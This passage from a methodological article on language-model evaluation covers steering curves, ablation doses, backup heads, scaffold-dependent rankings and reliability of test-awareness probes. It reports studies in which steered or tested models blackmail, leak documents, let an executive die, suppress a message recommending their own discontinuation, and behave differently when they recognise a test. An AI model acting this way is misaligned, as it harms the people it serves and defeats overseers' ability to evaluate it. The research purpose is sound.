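*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B much further, until the model stopped working. The model acted as an agent in 50 scenarios, with tools for running code, searching the web, handling files and asking the user for help. The table shows averages per scenario for a vector meant to increase autonomy. "Proactive" calls are all tool calls except questions to the user.

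| Steering strength | Questions to the user | Proactive tool calls | Scenarios with no tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The number of proactive calls rises and then falls as steering strength increases. A tester who stopped at a strength of 2 could fit a line to the first three points with an R² of 0.96, but the line would predict 4.7 proactive calls at a strength of 5, where the model made none.

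The choice of score can hide the collapse. One of Yap's measures counts a run as autonomous if the agent never asks the user anything. At a strength of 5, the agent no longer uses any tools, so 100% of runs count as autonomous even though the agent is useless.

Steering with a vector for eagerness to use tools had an effect closer to a threshold. The share of scenarios with no tool calls rose from 38% without steering to 52% and 58% at strengths of 1 and 2, then fell to 26% at 3, where the agent made about four calls per scenario, 88% of them web searches. With 50 scenarios per setting, the initial rise could just about be chance, but the fall from 58% to 26% is hard to attribute to chance. By contrast, the average number of proactive calls rose at every step, from 0.30 to 0.72, 1.48 and 4.00.

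Two other vectors, for persistence and risk-taking, only suppressed the agent's activity. Yap found that neither a vector's length nor the layer predicted the shape of its curve.

The contrast with the moral questionnaire probably comes from both the range tested and the way results were scored. Yu and colleagues computed an expected answer from the model's probabilities for the five options, which tends to change smoothly. An agent has to choose a tool, format the call correctly and keep going for several turns, and any of these can fail suddenly. Yap tested only one model, so it isn't clear how common each shape is.

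The stage at which researchers apply the vector is another reference value. Yap applied the autonomy vector at strength 2 while the model read the prompt, while it wrote its reply, or during both. Proactive calls averaged 0.30 without steering, 0.32 with steering only during writing, 1.16 only during reading, and 2.10 during both. Yap concludes that the model commits to asking or acting while it reads the prompt.

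However, the four averages form a two-by-two test, and they don't fully support that conclusion. Steering during writing added 0.02 calls by itself but 0.94 on top of steering during reading. The difference, an interaction contrast of 0.92, resembles gating. It is only about two standard errors from zero, so the test should be repeated before anyone relies on the result. Still, the slice for writing alone does not show that steering during writing never matters.

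### Prompts that move the wrong way

Most steering curves are averages over many prompts. Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a vector can work on average and still have no effect on some prompts, or shift the model's behaviour in the wrong direction on others. Researchers call this second group of prompts anti-steerable.

The same average slope can come from different shares of anti-steerable prompts. An average of +1 could mean that every prompt has a slope of +1, or that 60% have a slope of +3 and 40% have a slope of −2. A report on a steering vector should therefore give the share of anti-steerable prompts next to the average slope. Plotting a curve for each prompt, as in an ICE plot, also shows how large the reversed effect is on those prompts. Each prompt needs enough runs to tell a real effect from chance.

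Braun studied why steering is sometimes unreliable, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. To build a vector, Braun averaged the differences between the activations for paired examples with and without the behaviour. Steering was more reliable when those differences pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of example were well separated along the vector. Changing the style of the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Braun argues that some behaviours don't correspond to a single straight direction in the network, so adding the same vector for every prompt is right for some prompts and wrong for others.

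Steering can also have opposite effects in different scenarios. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a vector made from prompts that told Qwen3.6-27B either that a script would check its answer or that a human would evaluate it. Steering towards the script prompts made the model more likely to let an executive die in one test and to leak documents in another, but it made the model behave slightly better in the blackmail scenario. A tester who used only the blackmail scenario would have missed the harmful effect.

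*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found similar variation between models. The experimenters steered open-source reasoning models towards or away from awareness of being tested, and the size and direction of the change in behaviour depended on the model and the task. For harmful tasks presented as hypothetical, more awareness led to more compliance.

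### Control vectors

Developers now use steering in safety tests of their models. Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, reports that Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with vectors that contrasted, for example, fictional and real scenarios, which made the model mention less often that it was being tested. If a model misbehaves more under this kind of steering, the obvious interpretation is that recognising the test had been making it behave better.

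The method can work when the right answer is known in advance. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to behave differently when it was being evaluated, for instance by adding type hints (optional labels in Python code) only in evaluations. A steering vector then made it act during evaluation as it would in deployment. In a blackmail test, nobody knows beforehand what the model would do in deployment, so nobody can check whether the steered behaviour matches it.

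The UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach in the blackmail scenario with GLM-5, a model with public weights. The team also tested control vectors made from pairs of sentences unrelated to evaluation. One pair differed only in whether a woman placed a book on the top or bottom shelf. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, Smith's AI-generated news summary of the institute's work, reports that the bookshelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector that contrasted evaluation with deployment.

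The bookshelf vector also affected behaviour in both directions. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. When steered towards the top shelf, GLM-5 often said it was in an evaluation and did not blackmail anyone. Some effects did not grow steadily with steering strength. The team tracked performance in mathematics and tool use to check that steering hadn't simply broken the model. Smith reports that the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably detected real changes in behaviour under evaluation, but wants more evidence.

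These results make a single steering curve much harder to interpret. The curve shows that adding a particular vector changed the model's behaviour, but not that the concept in the vector's name was responsible, because pushing the activations equally far in an unrelated direction might have had the same effect.

In the comments under *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a reader replicated the automated-grading experiment and added a control of this kind, a random vector of the same length. The table shows the rates of harmful behaviour at steering strengths from negative to positive.

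| Vector | Murder, −0.1 to +0.1 | Murder, −0.3 to +0.3 | Leaking, −0.1 to +0.1 | Leaking, −0.3 to +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated grading | 54% to 88% | 14% to 84% | 72% to 88% | 34% to 92% |
| Random | 66% to 72% | 54% to 36% | 78% to 62% | 94% to 48% |

At the larger strengths, the random vector changed the leaking rate by 46 percentage points. The commenter considers the tests reliable only at ±0.1, but even there the random vector changed the rate by 16 points, as much as the real vector did. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 runs each. If so, chance could explain both 16-point differences but not the 46-point one.

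The murder results at ±0.1 are more convincing, with a difference of 34 points compared with 6 for the control. The random vector also had little effect on tests of truthfulness and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), even at ±0.3. So a control that has little effect on one test may still affect another.

One control vector is too few. With 19, all matched to the real one in length and layer, a tester could check whether the real vector shifts behaviour more than every control, the same one-in-20 check that Goldstein and colleagues used for ICE plots. Smith suggests relying less on unrelated vectors as a baseline because they aren't neutral, but that seems like a reason to use more of them, since the spread of their effects shows how large a shift an arbitrary vector can cause.

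Even a vector that beats its controls may combine several concepts. The commenter pointed out that the original prompts varied both who graded the answer and what the grader rewarded, which was correctness for the script and overall quality for the human. With the two separated, steering from −0.3 to +0.3 with the correctness-against-quality vector raised the leaking rate from 38% to 92%, while the machine-against-human vector raised it only from 82% to 90%. For reward hacking, however, the machine-against-human vector had most of the effect. "Automated grading" is therefore a rather poor name for what causes the leaking.

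### What replaces an ablated component

An ablation is usually a slice with two points, the intact model and the model with one component's output replaced. The replacement value matters as much as the meaning of "absent" does in a prompt. Researchers mostly use one of these:

- **Zero** is easy to apply, but the component may never output zero in normal use.
- **The mean** is the component's average output over a set of prompts. It is more typical, but the component then gives the same output for every prompt.
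- **A sampled value** comes from another prompt. It is realistic by itself, but the result depends on which prompt the researcher happens to draw.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They asked four language models to judge statements as true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the claimed fact. For a neuron that helps to distinguish them, let m be the midpoint between its activations on the two statements. Let Δ be its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the statement being tested. Replacing the activation with a value v gives a dose of

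λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the partner statement.

For example, suppose the activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner, so that m = 4. For the true statement, Δ = −4, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2. This pushes the neuron twice as far past the midpoint as a real false statement would, which goes beyond removing the sign that the statement is true. For the false statement, Δ = 4 and the dose is +2, so setting the neuron to zero doubles its signal that the statement is false.

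Replacing the neuron's value with a data-set mean of 4.5 gives smaller doses, 0.25 and −0.25. But if the two activations had been 4.1 and 3.9, the same mean would give doses of 5 and −5. Ahmad and colleagues point out that mean ablation is roughly neutral on average but can be a very large dose for pairs with similar activations. If the replacement value is sampled instead, the dose depends on which value is drawn.

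Extreme replacement values may explain some dramatic results. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) set the outputs of groups of roughly five to ten attention heads to zero in two reasoning models. When they zeroed heads they had linked to trivia questions, the smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0 on all four benchmarks. These heads could be essential for reasoning, or the zeros may have put the network into a state it couldn't recover from. Replacing the heads' outputs with their mean values would help separate the two explanations.

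Zeroing heads linked to reasoning raised the larger model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 40% to 53%. That is four more problems out of 30, which could easily be due to chance.

Researchers can also scale a component's output up or down, which gives more than two points. Park and colleagues scaled the output of heads that had emerged during training on mathematics problems. The score on MATH, another benchmark, rose from 56 to 60 when they multiplied the output by 1.3, and to 63 when they halved it. If those differences are real, the score is lower at the normal setting than on either side, and a tester who tried only one change would wrongly conclude that the opposite change lowers the score.

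### Self-repair

Ablating one component at a time can badly understate what each contributes, because other components may make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. It is a case of substitution, like the OR gates described earlier.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with GPT-2 Small, an early, closely studied language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads provide much of the signal for the correct name, but removing them reduces the margin between the logits of the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

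Single ablations underestimate the importance of the main heads, because the backups replace them, and of the backups, because the main heads are still working. Gong and colleagues prove that better measurements of the intact model can't always fix this. A backup that does nothing until the main heads fail can have exactly the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that never does anything.

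Their solution is to remove the main heads first. Let z be the model's logits, with a subscript for whatever has been removed: S for the set of main heads, u for a candidate backup, and 0 for nothing. Removing u from the intact model changes the logits by z_0 − z_u. Removing it after the main heads changes them by z_S − z_{S,u}. The method, conditional co-ablation, measures the size of each change and ranks candidates by how much the second exceeds the first. Subtracting the changes themselves gives

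(z_S − z_{S,u}) − (z_0 − z_u),

which is the interaction contrast with its sign reversed.

To test the method, Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads and checked where the eight known backups ranked. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would score 0.5.

| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.60 |
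| Best of the other scores from the intact model | 0.67 |
| Scores measured only after removing the main heads | 0.76 to 0.77 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.94 |

Identifying the backup heads requires comparing scores with and without the main heads, because heads that were already important also score highly once the main heads are removed. The choice of which heads to remove first also matters. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40.

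Even the best ranking had an average precision, a measure that depends more on the top of the list, of only 0.56 out of 1, compared with 0.10 for the strongest score from the intact model. The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. Across 12 further tests with known types of attention head, the method's ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11, but the average agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. Researchers also have to know the main components already, because the method only finds backups for components they supply.

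### Ablation as a dose

"Self-repair" suggests that the network reacts to damage. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent reaction comes from links that were active all along.

In a made-up network, component C adds 10 points to the score for the right answer, and component D reads C's output and subtracts 40% of it, so the intact network scores 6. Removing C also removes D's subtraction, and the score falls to 0. D follows the same rule throughout, but someone who knew that C adds 10 points and saw a loss of only 6 might conclude that D had repaired the other 4.

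Removing D alone raises the score to 10, and removing both gives 0. The interaction contrast is 0 − 0 − 10 + 6 = −4, even though the network only adds outputs and multiplies them by constants. Two components can therefore interact in an ablation test just because one feeds into the other.

A normal ablation can't distinguish a standing link of this kind from a backup that switches on, because it compares only two points. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the dose. If a backup switches on after damage, its contribution should stay flat until the signal has fallen far enough and then rise. With a standing link, it should change in proportion to the dose:

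E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here E is a downstream unit's contribution to the right answer, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the ablated component, and γ is the strength of the link. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. At the normal dose of 1, the unit contributes −2, so it counts against the right answer. At a dose of 0 it contributes +1, and at −1 it contributes +4. An ablation that put the dose at −1 would make the unit look like a backup that had compensated for the ablated component. Ahmad and colleagues call units with a negative γ counterweights and those with a positive γ relays.

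In each of the four models, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the true-or-false answer. The next experiment changed the dose on these neurons and measured 81 later units whose weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth. For 68 of these units, γ was reliably different from zero, and of those 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

The experimenters fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at the half-doses between. The typical error was about 9% of a unit's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. These results fit a link that holds throughout this range much better than one that switches on suddenly. They don't prove that the relationship is exactly linear, since another smooth curve could pass through the same few points, and the responses levelled off at doses beyond −1.

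The weights give some further support. Units whose input weights aligned more closely with the ablated neuron's output tended to have larger values of γ, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. But this alignment predicted a unit's effect in the intact model about equally well, so it isn't specific evidence about how the unit responds to ablation.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the circuit in GPT-2 Small that chooses between names. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the linear rule, and all seven were counterweights. Some of Gong and colleagues' results fit this account too. The eight backup heads added 0.57 to the margin before the main heads were removed and 1.68 afterwards, so as a group they were already active before the removal. Their contribution also rose gradually as more of the main heads were removed.

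When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads but held the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' change in output does protect the answer. Whether that change comes from a standing link or a switch, a single ablation understates the main heads' direct contribution.

The dose experiments cover only a narrow kind of behaviour, mostly one-token true-or-false answers. Thirteen of the 81 units failed the test for a reliable link, and the selection favoured units with recognisable vocabulary, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ elsewhere. In models with two main neurons, changing both at low doses also affected some later units by more than the sum of the separate effects. A dose curve for one neuron is therefore still a one-variable slice, and its slope can depend on the other neuron's activity.

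## Comparing models when their order depends on the test setting

A table that ranks models by score is also a one-variable slice. Only the model varies, while the prompt, the scoring method and the scaffold (the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and memory) stay at reference values.

Suppose model A leads model B when the tester uses prompt p. With another prompt, q, the gap between them is

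f(A, q) − f(B, q) = [f(A, p) − f(B, p)] + C,

where C is the interaction contrast between the choice of model and the choice of prompt. A prompt that lowers both scores by 20 points has C = 0 and leaves the gap alone. A prompt that costs A four points more than B reverses a three-point lead. Closely matched models can therefore swap places because of an interaction too small to matter for most other purposes.

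### Rankings under different scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusal. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends each part to the model in a separate call and combines the answers. The table shows the share of safe responses for the five models with data on all four benchmarks.

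| Model | Direct | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 66.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 55.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 67.9% |

Llama moved from last place to second, and Opus's lead over it shrank from 18 points to 2. On the sycophancy questions alone, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8.

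Part of the explanation is that most of the questions were multiple-choice, but the calls that worked on the separate parts rarely included the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions, four of the models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, but Llama recovered nothing. So the scaffold had partly changed the test, which affected some models more than others.

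The answer format can also change which model scores higher. On 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 beat Opus by 57% to 42% in multiple-choice form, but Opus won by 75% to 60% when the models answered in their own words. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the written ones, so the reversal could come partly from the scoring.

Other researchers have found similar changes of order among agents, though not on every benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely rankings of the same models agree across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It estimates agreement at 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, and 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) covers 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Kimi did best with the same scaffold on all three benchmarks,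 but the best scaffold for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek depended on the benchmark.

However, a single large change of rank is weak evidence. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests four models on banking conduct rules, using different scaffolds (also called harnesses). Qwen3.8 Flash Next came first at 93.6% when the scaffold included a reviewer, and last at 82.1% when the model had to search for the bank's policy. But each combination of model and scaffold had only 156 cases, and the test for an interaction between the two gave p = 0.07, so chance remains a reasonable explanation.

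### One probe and 36 pairs of prompts

Model size is a popular horizontal axis for questions about safety, such as whether larger models are better at recognising tests.

Some researchers try to read this recognition from a model's activations. They contrast prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that describe ordinary deployment, as is done for many steering vectors. They only measure how far the model's activations lie along the resulting direction, which they call a probe, and add nothing to the model.

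To score the probe, they apply it to a separate set of test questions and ordinary requests. At each layer they calculate the AUC, the chance that a random test question lies further along the direction than a random ordinary request. The model's score is the AUC's largest distance from 0.5 (guessing) across all layers, so it runs from 0 to 0.5.

There are thousands of ways to tell a model in a prompt that it is being evaluated, and the method doesn't specify which to use. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tests how much this choice matters. Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, wrapped identical task text in each, and built a probe from each of the 36 evaluation–deployment pairs. The main experiment used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

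The three probes in this table share one evaluation framing, which describes a trial monitored by human supervisors. Only the deployment framing differs.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

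Researchers would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested if they used only the first framing, and less aware if they used only the third. A correlation on four points can also mean very little. In the third row, the smallest model has a high score and the other three are nearly level, so −0.82 doesn't describe a steady decline.

Over all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. The smallest model scored highest with 11 pairs and the largest with 14. When Noël split the 400 scoring items into random halves, the two halves gave similar slopes for each pair, with a correlation of 0.87 after a standard correction for the smaller samples, so the differences between pairs aren't just noise from the choice of test questions.

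In earlier studies, Chaudhary and colleagues found in 2025 that scores rose with model size, while Manek reported in 2026 that they fell. Noël attributes the disagreement to differences in the studies' prompts. The 36 pairs show that prompts could have caused it, but not that they did, because the two studies also used largely different models.

One could object that Noël wrote unusually varied prompts and then measured that variety. Noël replies that the correlations from both earlier studies fall within the range of the 36 pairs, so the range covers what researchers do in practice. I think this is weak evidence, because the range runs from −0.99 to +0.94 and nearly any correlation would fall inside it.

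A better defence is that the prompts describe deployment in natural ways, as an agent midway through a job, a model behind an app or a private chat. Noël also accepts that the 36 pairs were designed, not sampled from what researchers write, so the size of the prompt effect applies only to this set.

A probe could also score well by detecting the format of the prompts, a weakness that better prompts wouldn't fix. The test questions in the scoring set are multiple-choice and the ordinary requests come from real users, so a simple program that counts words can separate them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.993. When Noël shuffled the labels that give Manek's probe its meaning, the resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

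### Variance components and reliability

Generalizability theory estimates how consistent a ranking would be across test settings. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it from the 1960s onwards for educational and psychological tests. It splits scores into terms as functional ANOVA does, but treats the prompts and questions as samples from larger populations. It then estimates the variance of each term across those populations, called a variance component.

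Only the terms that involve the model can affect a ranking. A hard question, or a prompt that lowers every score equally, leaves the order unchanged. For a test that averages over k prompts and n questions, the reliability coefficient is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mp/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn)).

Here σ²_m is the variance of the models' long-run averages, σ²_mp is the model-by-prompt component, σ²_mi is the model-by-item component (an item is one question), and σ²_res is the remaining variance. The numerator is the variation a tester wants to measure, and the denominator is the variation in the test's averages. A coefficient of 1 means the choice of prompts and questions adds no error to the comparison, and 0 means the ranking gives no information about the long-run order.

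In an invented example, the variance components, in squared percentage points, are 9 for the model, 16 for model-by-prompt, 400 for model-by-item and 800 for the rest. The last two are large because the answer to a single question is scored only as right or wrong.

| Prompts | Questions | Runs per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 0.47 |
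| 1 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 400 | 6,400 | 0.81 |

With one prompt, every question carries the same model-by-prompt effect, so averaging over more questions can't remove it or raise the coefficient above 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36. Spreading the same 6,400 runs over 16 prompts raises the coefficient to 0.81.

These coefficients are easier to interpret as the chance of putting two randomly chosen models in the right order. If the effects are normally distributed, a coefficient of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance, 0.36 to about 70%, and 0.81 to about 86%.

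In Noël's main experiment, the model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores, and the model-by-prompt component was 13.4 times the model-by-item component. With one pair of prompts and one sample of items, the coefficient was 0.018, which corresponds to the right order about 54% of the time. Unlimited items would raise the coefficient only to 0.021, whereas unlimited prompt pairs with the same item sample would raise it to 0.541.

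A common target is 0.80. Noël calculates that about nine prompt pairs would be enough to reach it if the models differed as much as published scores suggest. In Noël's own measurements, the four models' scores, averaged over all the pairs, spanned only 0.023, compared with 0.102 in the published figures. With differences that small, a tester would need more items as well as more prompts.

The 36 pairs also contain less information than 36 independent prompts would, because they reuse the same six framings of each kind. Treating them as independent gives a coefficient of 0.629 for the full experiment, but the correct analysis gives 0.257.

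Like the prompt, the scoring code is a hidden choice. Noël wrote 12 versions of it that all fitted the published description but differed in details such as which layers to include and how to encode line breaks. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component in that analysis.

### How far the probe result extends

Four models are too few to estimate precisely how much models vary, so the figures of 0.8% and 13.4 are rough even for the Qwen2.5 family. Noël repeated the experiment with six sizes of Qwen3 and four sizes of OLMo-2, the largest with 32 billion parameters. In both families, the correlations were again positive or negative depending on the prompts. For Qwen3, the model's share of the variance was 3.2%, and the model-by-prompt component was 7.7 times the model-by-item component. For OLMo-2, the corresponding figures were 13.1% and 2.1 times.

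The warning about using a single pair of prompts therefore applies to all three families, but more strongly to some than to others. For OLMo-2, 83% of the pairs gave a positive correlation, so most researchers who picked one pair would at least agree on the direction of the correlation. The result concerns one way of building a probe, tested on models much smaller than frontier models, and doesn't show whether models recognise tests.

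### A coefficient between 0 and 0.88

Gringras applied the same theory to safety scores, treating the scaffolds and benchmarks as samples. The coefficient for a composite score over all four benchmarks was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. By the conversion above, that interval means that ranking two models by their composite scores could be right anywhere from 50% to about 89% of the time.

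The interval is too wide to show that composite scores are useless or to justify relying on one to decide whether to release a model. It is wide mainly because the analysis had only five models. The estimate also changed a lot with the choice of data. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.00 before Gringras excluded some faulty records.

The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the random variance, so the ranking depends heavily on which benchmarks go into the composite. Gringras projects that using 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise the coefficient to 0.51. Testing more models would narrow the interval, but wouldn't by itself make the ranking more reliable.

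In another breakdown of the same experiment, the interaction between model and benchmark explains only 1.9% of the variance. That breakdown covers individual yes-or-no outcomes. Of their variance, 78% is among responses from the same model, scaffold and benchmark, and 15% comes from differences between the benchmarks' average scores. The 59% figure comes from an analysis of averages and appears to leave out those differences between benchmarks. An interaction that explains little of the variance in single answers can therefore still account for much of what determines a ranking.

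### Evidence that prompts matter little

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, are much more reassuring about prompts. They had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, using three types of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request with extra detail about the rating scale. They compared the ratings with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learnt, then divided the variance of the squared error into components. They argue that prompts, including their interactions with the model, account for little of this variance compared with other sources.

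| Component | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 7% | 2% to 18% |
| Prompt | 2% | 0% to 58% |
| Model by prompt | 2% | 0% to 4% |
| Model by prompt by transcript | 14% | 4% to 17% |
| Model by rating task by transcript | 19% | 5% to 23% |
| Remainder | 24% | 6% to 29% |

The figures only partly support this. Three prompts are too few to estimate the effect of prompts in general precisely, and the interval for that effect reaches 58%. The three-way interaction, at 14%, isn't small, and it means that changing the prompt changes the error on particular lessons differently for different models. The separately estimated terms that involve the prompt add up to about 24%.

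However, the results are better for ranking the models than that total suggests. The effect of the prompt alone is the same for every model, so it doesn't change their order, and the three-way interaction shrinks when the tester averages over many lessons. The model component is over three times the model-by-prompt component. With plenty of lessons and the same four rating tasks, these shares imply a coefficient of about 0.7 for a single prompt, compared with 0.021 for Noël's probes. Hardy and Kim didn't calculate this coefficient, because they were studying errors on particular lessons and treated the models as instruments.

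Two other studies also found small prompt effects. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 15 models and found that the typical effect of prompt wording was about 14% of the spread between models. Some models in the middle of the ranking moved several places, but this meant little because their scores were so close, and the strong models stayed clearly ahead of the weak ones. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that prompt terms contributed only 2.7% of the variance of the average score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

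### Why the results differ

One reason is how much the models differ. The models in *MÖVE* ranged from weak to strong, whereas Noël's four came from one family and had nearly equal average scores. The same prompt effect can reorder Noël's models while barely changing the ranking in *MÖVE*.

The prompts also served different purposes in the two studies. In the teaching study, each prompt asked for the same rating in a different way. In Noël's experiment, the prompts determined the direction along which the researcher measured, so changing them was more like changing the test than rewording a question. Two directions built from the same pair of prompts but different items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. For different pairs of prompts, the similarity was only 0.37.

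Whether a prompt counts as a rewording of a test or as a different test can decide the result. Messing left out a fifth MMLU prompt because it didn't tell models to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they gave an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share from 2.7% to 70%. Excluding the prompt was sensible for measuring knowledge, but a developer whose product might use such a prompt would want to know about the failure.

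Prompts can also have a small effect on average but a larger one through their interaction with another input. Messing analysed a safety benchmark in which three language models judged the responses. By itself, the wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score, but its interaction with the choice of judge contributed 12.4%.

Scaffolds can affect comparisons between models even where wording doesn't. Messing reanalysed results for 17 models and six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and estimated that the interaction between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. For two models tested in a single scaffold, this adds about ±10 points of uncertainty to the gap between their scores. The leaderboard's own intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other, but the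 intervals overlapped for all 16 once Messing included the interaction.

Whether this interaction counts as error depends on the question. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing several scaffolds when comparing the models themselves, but treating the scaffold as part of the system when the deployed combination matters. A company that has settled on a scaffold and a prompt can rank models in that set-up, and more test questions will make its ranking more reliable. Someone who claims that one model is safer than another in general, or that awareness of testing grows with model size, needs results from a range of set-ups.

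## How large interactions are in tests of language models

Measuring an interaction usually takes more runs than measuring a main effect, so it is worth doing only if interactions are large enough to change a conclusion. In a study with more than 600,000 test runs, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute judged that the interactions probably weren't that large.

### Twelve factors in 11 environments

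*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. Each workplace gave the model a chance to engage in "unsanctioned" behaviour, meaning acting on its own in a way that breaks norms or goes against what people intended. In one workplace, the model picks out important Slack messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model.

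The researchers varied 12 factors. They called six of them strategic, because these change what a model with goals of its own would gain or risk by misbehaving. Examples are a threat of replacement, a goal conflict and the prospect of human review. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and instructions to act independently. For each run, they drew the value of every factor at random and independently of the others. With 628,653 runs, they fitted the model

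log(p/(1 − p)) = b + c_1(F_1) + … + c_12(F_12),

where p is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, b is a baseline for the particular model and environment, and c_i(F_i) is the contribution of factor i at its current value. The formula has no interaction terms, so each factor shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the values of the others.

Four factors had the largest effects: giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. AISI's summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, puts the effects of goals and goal conflicts at roughly a factor of 1.5 each. Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what the formula could explain, and for most models the share was between 30% and 70%. AISI acknowledges that this share depends on which 12 factors the researchers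 chose. The share showed no clear trend with model capability, although more capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts.

These estimates are not slices, because the other factors vary at random. Each estimate describes a factor's effect across many combinations, so no single set of reference values can distort it. Leaving out interactions matters mainly to someone who wants to know the effect in one particular combination.

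### Why the study left interactions out

In an appendix, Järviniemi and colleagues say they didn't pursue interactions because the estimates are less certain, many interactions would average out across models and environments, and interactions are probably smaller than main effects. They did run one exploratory test of whether models responded more to "action efficacy" (whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything) when the models had a goal, when nobody was checking their actions, or when the prompt contained particular reasoning instructions. They found no significant interactions.

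In theory this was a good place to look for an interaction, since a model that misbehaves to achieve something should respond most to efficacy when it has a goal. But efficacy had only a small effect overall, and the researchers think they expressed it more subtly than the threats and goal conflicts. If the models barely detected it, it could hardly interact with anything. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether other factors, such as threats and goal conflicts, interact.

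The way the researchers built the environments may also have reduced interactions. Early versions typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers looked for changes that raised its average rate over random combinations of factors. This sensibly avoided tuning an environment to one combination, but it also favoured environments in which models misbehave under many combinations over those in which a single combination triggers the behaviour.

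### Precision

The first reason is correct for small interactions. In a two-by-two test, the main effect of A is

½[(p_11 − p_01) + (p_10 − p_00)].

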